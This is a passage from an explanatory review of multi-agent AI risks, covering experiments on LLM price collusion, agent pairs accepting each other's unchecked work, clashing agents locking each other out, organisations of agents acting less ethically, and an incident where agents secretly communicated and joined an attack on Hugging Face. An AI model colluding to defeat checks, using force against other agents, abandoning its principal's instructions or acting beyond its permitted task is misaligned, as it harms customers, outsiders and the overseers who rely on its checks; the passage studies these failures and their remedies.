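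The researchers varied one feature at a time in the two-seller logit market, with five runs each, to find out which change mattered. Choosing a range of prices instead of a single one made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the price index.

Hiding rivals' prices from agents does not reliably prevent collusion. In one run with identical products, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It raised its own prices as its rival did, and the market price ended at about twice the competitive level. In a comparable run with visible prices, the market price ended higher, close to the maximum allowed.

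Keppo and colleagues and Bichler and colleagues agree that what sellers know about each other's prices affects collusion. Lee calls collusion a property of the model, while Bichler and colleagues attribute it to the whole set-up, but they differ mainly because Lee varied the models and Bichler and colleagues varied the set-up. Some differences between sellers weaken collusion, but all three studies found combinations of unlike sellers that kept prices high, so variety alone doesn't restore competition.

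### Collusion that outlasts its reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether collusion continues once its original incentive has gone, which none of these experiments did. It uses pairs of agents that check each other's work. A rule lets an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete record of how the partner did it, but the agents' messages are too short to contain the record. The agents can therefore follow the rule only by rejecting the work, while the reward usually favours accepting it. If both accept, anyone who relies on the checks is worse off.

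Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models, stopping each history once the two agents had accepted each other's unchecked work twice. He then continued every history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted from then on.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
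| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received the reward never accepted each other's work. The reward was therefore needed to start the behaviour but not to sustain it.

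When one agent was replaced after the reward stopped, mutual acceptance of unchecked work ended only because the newcomer always refused it. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its decisions with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, newcomers often learned to accept it too. Collusion appeared within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent, and in 4 of 15 pairs of new agents. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. By contrast, collusion between Q-learners largely broke down when Calvano and colleagues gave them unfamiliar partners.

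Deleting only the past messages from the agents' memory ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents and reduced it to 45% with Gemini, but DeepSeek agents still accepted every time.

In another test, agents whose records consisted mostly of rejections started accepting almost as soon as a new rule allowed it, which suggests that the colluding agents weren't simply repeating themselves. Cahyono concludes that the colluding agents had come to treat a summary as enough evidence. He considers this a reasonable response to an impossible rule at first, but harder to justify once the reward has stopped.

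An agent that keeps accepting while its partner refuses is acting out of habit more than agreement, so the results may not apply to price cartels. Cahyono also tried two market games, but new agents in those games didn't start out competing, so he couldn't tell persistent collusion from ordinary behaviour. The main experiment included only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, which may exaggerate how persistent collusion is.

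### Comparing the remedies

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) looks for remedies in the ways people already fight cartels. According to Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, its categories include sanctions, leniency for members who report a cartel, monitoring, changes to the market and governance. Researchers have tested only some of these on language models:

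| Remedy | How it works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about monitoring | Changes the instructions | Price index fell from 0.57 to 0.24 |
| Instruction to avoid collusion | Changes the instructions | Prices fell almost to cost with GPT-5-mini |
| Written ban | Changes the instructions | No reliable improvement |
| Damages for overcharging | Reduces the profit from high prices | Price index fell from 0.57 to 0.08 |
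| Public rules with sanctions | Detects and penalises collusion | Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% |
| Another seller with random prices | Adds competition | Prices fell below the competitive level |
| Different models | May make coordination harder | No consistent effect |
| Making the rule possible to follow | Removes the cause | Agents rejected faulty work in 133 of 135 cases |

**Instructions** gave the least consistent results. The warning comes from Garra, who tested each remedy in seven runs with each wording. The table gives the results for the profitability wording. Keppo and colleagues tested the instruction to avoid collusion. It lowered prices to 1.04, 29% below the competitive level, so a firm would have little reason to use it. Regulators would also find it hard to check whether a firm was using it.

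**Sanctions** work by making collusion less profitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a market in which companies choose how much of several products to make, and can collude by dividing the products between them. A public rulebook listed the violations and penalties. One program checked the market results for evidence of violations, and another imposed the listed penalties and recorded them. They also tested the written ban, which carried no penalties, in the same market, and ran each condition 90 times. The enforcement system is a central coordinator in the strict sense, because it changes the agents' payoffs while they act.

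In Garra's study, agents paid damages that grew with the amount and duration of overcharging. They saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, yet prices came down. In Cahyono's experiment, an unexplained penalty had no significant effect. The two studies used very different tasks, but they also differed in timing. Garra applied damages from the start, while Cahyono introduced the penalty only after the agents had begun to collude. Penalties may be better at preventing collusion than at ending it.

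**Removing the cause**, a limit on message length, worked best in Cahyono's experiment, and nobody had to detect the collusion first. Once the agents could send complete records, those that had been colluding rejected deliberately faulty work almost as reliably as agents with no memory of colluding. Sellers collude because high prices are profitable when their rivals charge them too, which is much harder to change than a message limit. Hiding sellers' prices from one another would remove one condition that helps them collude, but in many markets customers have to see those prices.

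## Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group?

Developers mostly train and test models one at a time. To rely on those tests for a whole group of agents, one has to accept an argument like this:

1. Each agent follows the wishes of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.
2. The group's conduct is the sum of its members' conduct.
3. Therefore the group is safe.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because principals can want things that are harmful or incompatible. The colluding pricing agents earned their sellers more money at the customers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that aligning each agent with its own principal doesn't prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

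The second premise fails when safety doesn't compose. A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Leaving room to pass in a corridor, for example, doesn't compose. If two robots each block a different half, either one alone leaves room, but together they close the corridor.

Anderson says in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents may not be corrigible, or willing to accept correction or shutdown, even if every member is. Suppose each agent stops when asked but hands its unfinished job to another agent. The job then continues until no agent is left to take it over. A group can also do harm that no member would knowingly do alone. In 2025, hackers split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents.

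### When instructions clash

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour trials per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and repeatedly shut down each other's programs. A trial could end in four ways:

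- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.
- **No settlement:** the conflict continued until time ran out.

Most trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or no settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce had often realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. These agents removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

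The fighting agents followed their instructions, but probably not their principals' wishes, since someone who wants a program in Rust is unlikely to want colleagues locked out. The truces didn't give every principal what they had asked for either. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The Rust agent had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. An agent that gives up its task in a deal with other agents ends the conflict, but its principal may have wanted to make that decision.

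### Teams with a common task

Agents can also work together badly even when they share a goal. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code independently.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that models process), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But the independent agents had to search the core code, and about half of the team's finds lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. The team's larger total is weak evidence that communication helps, because its members could also choose where to look. Still, the team's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds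 of flaw, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

Teams did worse when their members depended on each other's work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams, others had prescribed roles, and others had one agent as chief executive who assigned the work. All the games were bad, and how the groups were organized hardly mattered.

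The models differed in how they worked together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted and few became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited the same files and got most of their changes accepted.

In a third experiment, groups of four had to pool what they knew to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual members knew showed that the other was better. Over 400 trials per model, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of trials with Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models. If each group had voted together on the result of a single coin toss, it would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right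 almost every time, so the groups failed because members didn't share what they knew or the others didn't give it enough weight.

Simply making agents more trusting wouldn't solve this, because an agent that believes every colleague will accept lies as well as crucial private facts. Anthropic also had agents choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

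Anthropic concludes that capable models aren't automatically cooperative. Sonnet 5, for example, shared code more successfully than Mythos Preview, and o3 often failed to send colleagues information in Yadav et al.'s experiments, although it could do the work. Mythos 5 is a weaker example, since it was both highly capable and the best at pooling facts and making peace. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so their greater skill also made them quicker to use force.

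### Organisations and single agents

In these experiments, poor teamwork mostly harmed the team's own results. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether a team that works well might treat outsiders worse than a single agent would.

The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations built from the same model. In ten, a consultancy had to advise a client, for example on how to raise a bank's profits. They based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were software tasks. One was to recommend news articles, where false stories attracted more readers, and the other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

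Organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goal but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, another model graded ethics against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents also refused more tasks, but the gap was still 2.27 points excluding refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organisations' proposals less ethical.

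Shen and colleagues identified two causes in the agents' records:

- **Divided tasks.** Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but those with a narrow one, such as financial projections, often didn't. A constraint that the manager left out of an assignment tended to disappear.
- **Ineffective objections.** Consultancy agents ignored colleagues who raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. In the news task, one agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

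The second premise fails here because agents act differently inside an organisation. An agent working alone has to consider the whole task, while a member may consider only its own part and assume that someone else is checking the rest.

With the newer Opus 4.5, though, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings, so it isn't inevitable. The table shows the differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

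| Setting | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Where the ethics gap closed, the organisations also lost most of their business advantage. The two GPT models tested showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini had trouble operating as an organisation at all. The study therefore shows that good conduct can fail to carry over to a group, but it does not establish that this usually happens.

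### A majority can override a preference

Agents can also behave differently in a group without any division of labour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used groups of 50 agents, nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. As in the earlier majority-following experiment, an agent saw everyone else's current choice and then made its own. This time the agents could also have a preference, or bias, h. If m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, the probability of choosing that option is

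P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1],

where β is the majority force. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first option 69% of the time. But if more than about 72% of the group starts with the second option, that majority tends to grow until it reaches about 94%. The group can then stay there for a very long time, although every member leans the other way.

A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

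√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is about 0.27 for β = 2. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5-mini.

An outsider can also push a group into such a state. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured opinion on a question about gender, then removed them. The original 50 agents kept that opinion. On renewable energy, where the model's bias was strong, even 225 added agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily.

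De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on a different opinion from the one it would reach from an even start. Misalignment in this sense isn't necessarily harmful, since the pairs included cats and dogs, and in many political pairs neither side is clearly the safe one. The agents also saw only a list of opinions, with no arguments. But the experiment shows that asking each agent separately for its opinion may not reveal what the group will do.

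### Agents that gave up their own chances

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

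Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by accident, and they tried to find a way to pass that would work for everyone. Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its only chance to solve its task. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find volunteers for these, usually agents that had nearly used up their budgets.

One agent still had a very large budget and questioned whether it should give up its chance. Others urged it to, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. Another had promised to take part but tried to delay. A recruiter told it that its score was already lost and that the results would "save hundreds", and it apparently gave in. But the agent that had first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own, judging that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the group.

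i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from the sociologist Or Rubin: agents may give in to pressure because their training made them agreeable, they may imitate the self-sacrifice in human writing, or they may have trained for a shared reward.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues for the last of these. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving its task, and running an experiment would reduce that chance to zero but raise ten other agents' chances by 5 percentage points each. If a solved task is worth 1, an agent rewarded only for its own task expects to lose 0.2 by running the experiment, while an agent rewarded for the group's total expects to gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. OpenAI has said that it trains agents to work together and believes this training led some of them to collaborate without permission,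 but it hasn't confirmed that those agents shared a reward.

A reader of the post suggests in a comment that the agents may simply have learned to follow other agents' instructions. If so, their sacrifices should depend on who asks and how insistently, whereas with a shared reward they should depend on the expected benefit to the group. METR's cases include examples of both patterns.

*Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* argues that self-interest could be enough to explain self-sacrifice. Before the agents know who will have to sacrifice, each would gain from a binding agreement that a few of them will. The author later doubted this explanation, because ordinary reinforcement learning may not teach agents to keep such an agreement when their turn comes. A commenter suggests more simply that the volunteers thought they had nothing left to lose. This fits several of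 METR's cases, in which the agents believed they had already spoiled their own attempts. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little by helping others, so these cases are weak evidence of altruism.

The incident is also weak evidence that well-behaved agents make a badly behaved group, because the agents were not well behaved to begin with. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Anderson adds that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the message board. The group did make their misconduct more effective.

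### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among agents into three kinds, according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate | A group doesn't pool its facts |
| Conflict | Different | They fail to cooperate | Agents fight over a program's language |
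| Collusion | Usually competing | They cooperate when they shouldn't | Sellers agree on minimum prices |

The consultancy that Shen and colleagues studied doesn't fit neatly into the table. Its agents were supposed to cooperate, and they produced what the client wanted, but they harmed outsiders in doing so.

Training that prevents one kind of failure can make another more likely. Anderson reports that, according to OpenAI, training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents. That is useful in a team, but it also makes them easier to recruit for a project nobody approved. In another case, after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour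 disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a team isn't a simple solution either. Anderson expects it to encourage agents to exaggerate what they did and hide useful work so that others can't take credit for it.

### Will better training solve most of this?

But many of these failures may come from models that never learned to work in groups. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train models to divide up work and resolve conflicts themselves, so people will no longer have to write detailed roles for them. It compares such roles to the instruction "let's think step by step", which models needed until training made it unnecessary.

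Some of the later evidence supports this. Opus 4.5 closed most of the ethics gap in two settings, Sonnet 5 could share code, and Mythos 5 usually made peace. Simple rules can also help weaker models. Yadav and colleagues found that explicit protocols doubled the performance of models that struggled with the task, and that small rewards for sharing helped models that could do the work but cooperated little.

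There is less evidence that clear roles are enough. Naming a chief executive made little difference to the games. Shen and colleagues found the ethics gap in organisations with many different structures, and simply adding reviewers didn't close it.

Shared forums help agents coordinate, whatever their goal. Anthropic suggests that one might have prevented the flooded job queue. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used their message board to assign work, veto risky actions and sign messages so others could verify the sender. These practices are useful for a team, and they also helped the agents carry out the attack.

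Common training is therefore most promising against miscoordination, where everyone wants the agents to cooperate. It can also make conflicts less destructive, but it can't settle whose instructions should prevail when principals disagree. It may make collusion worse, because agents that cooperate easily may also cooperate when they should compete or check each other. Epoch AI mostly considers agents that work for the same user or come from the same company, and expects the future to be much less predictable when agents from different companies have competing interests.
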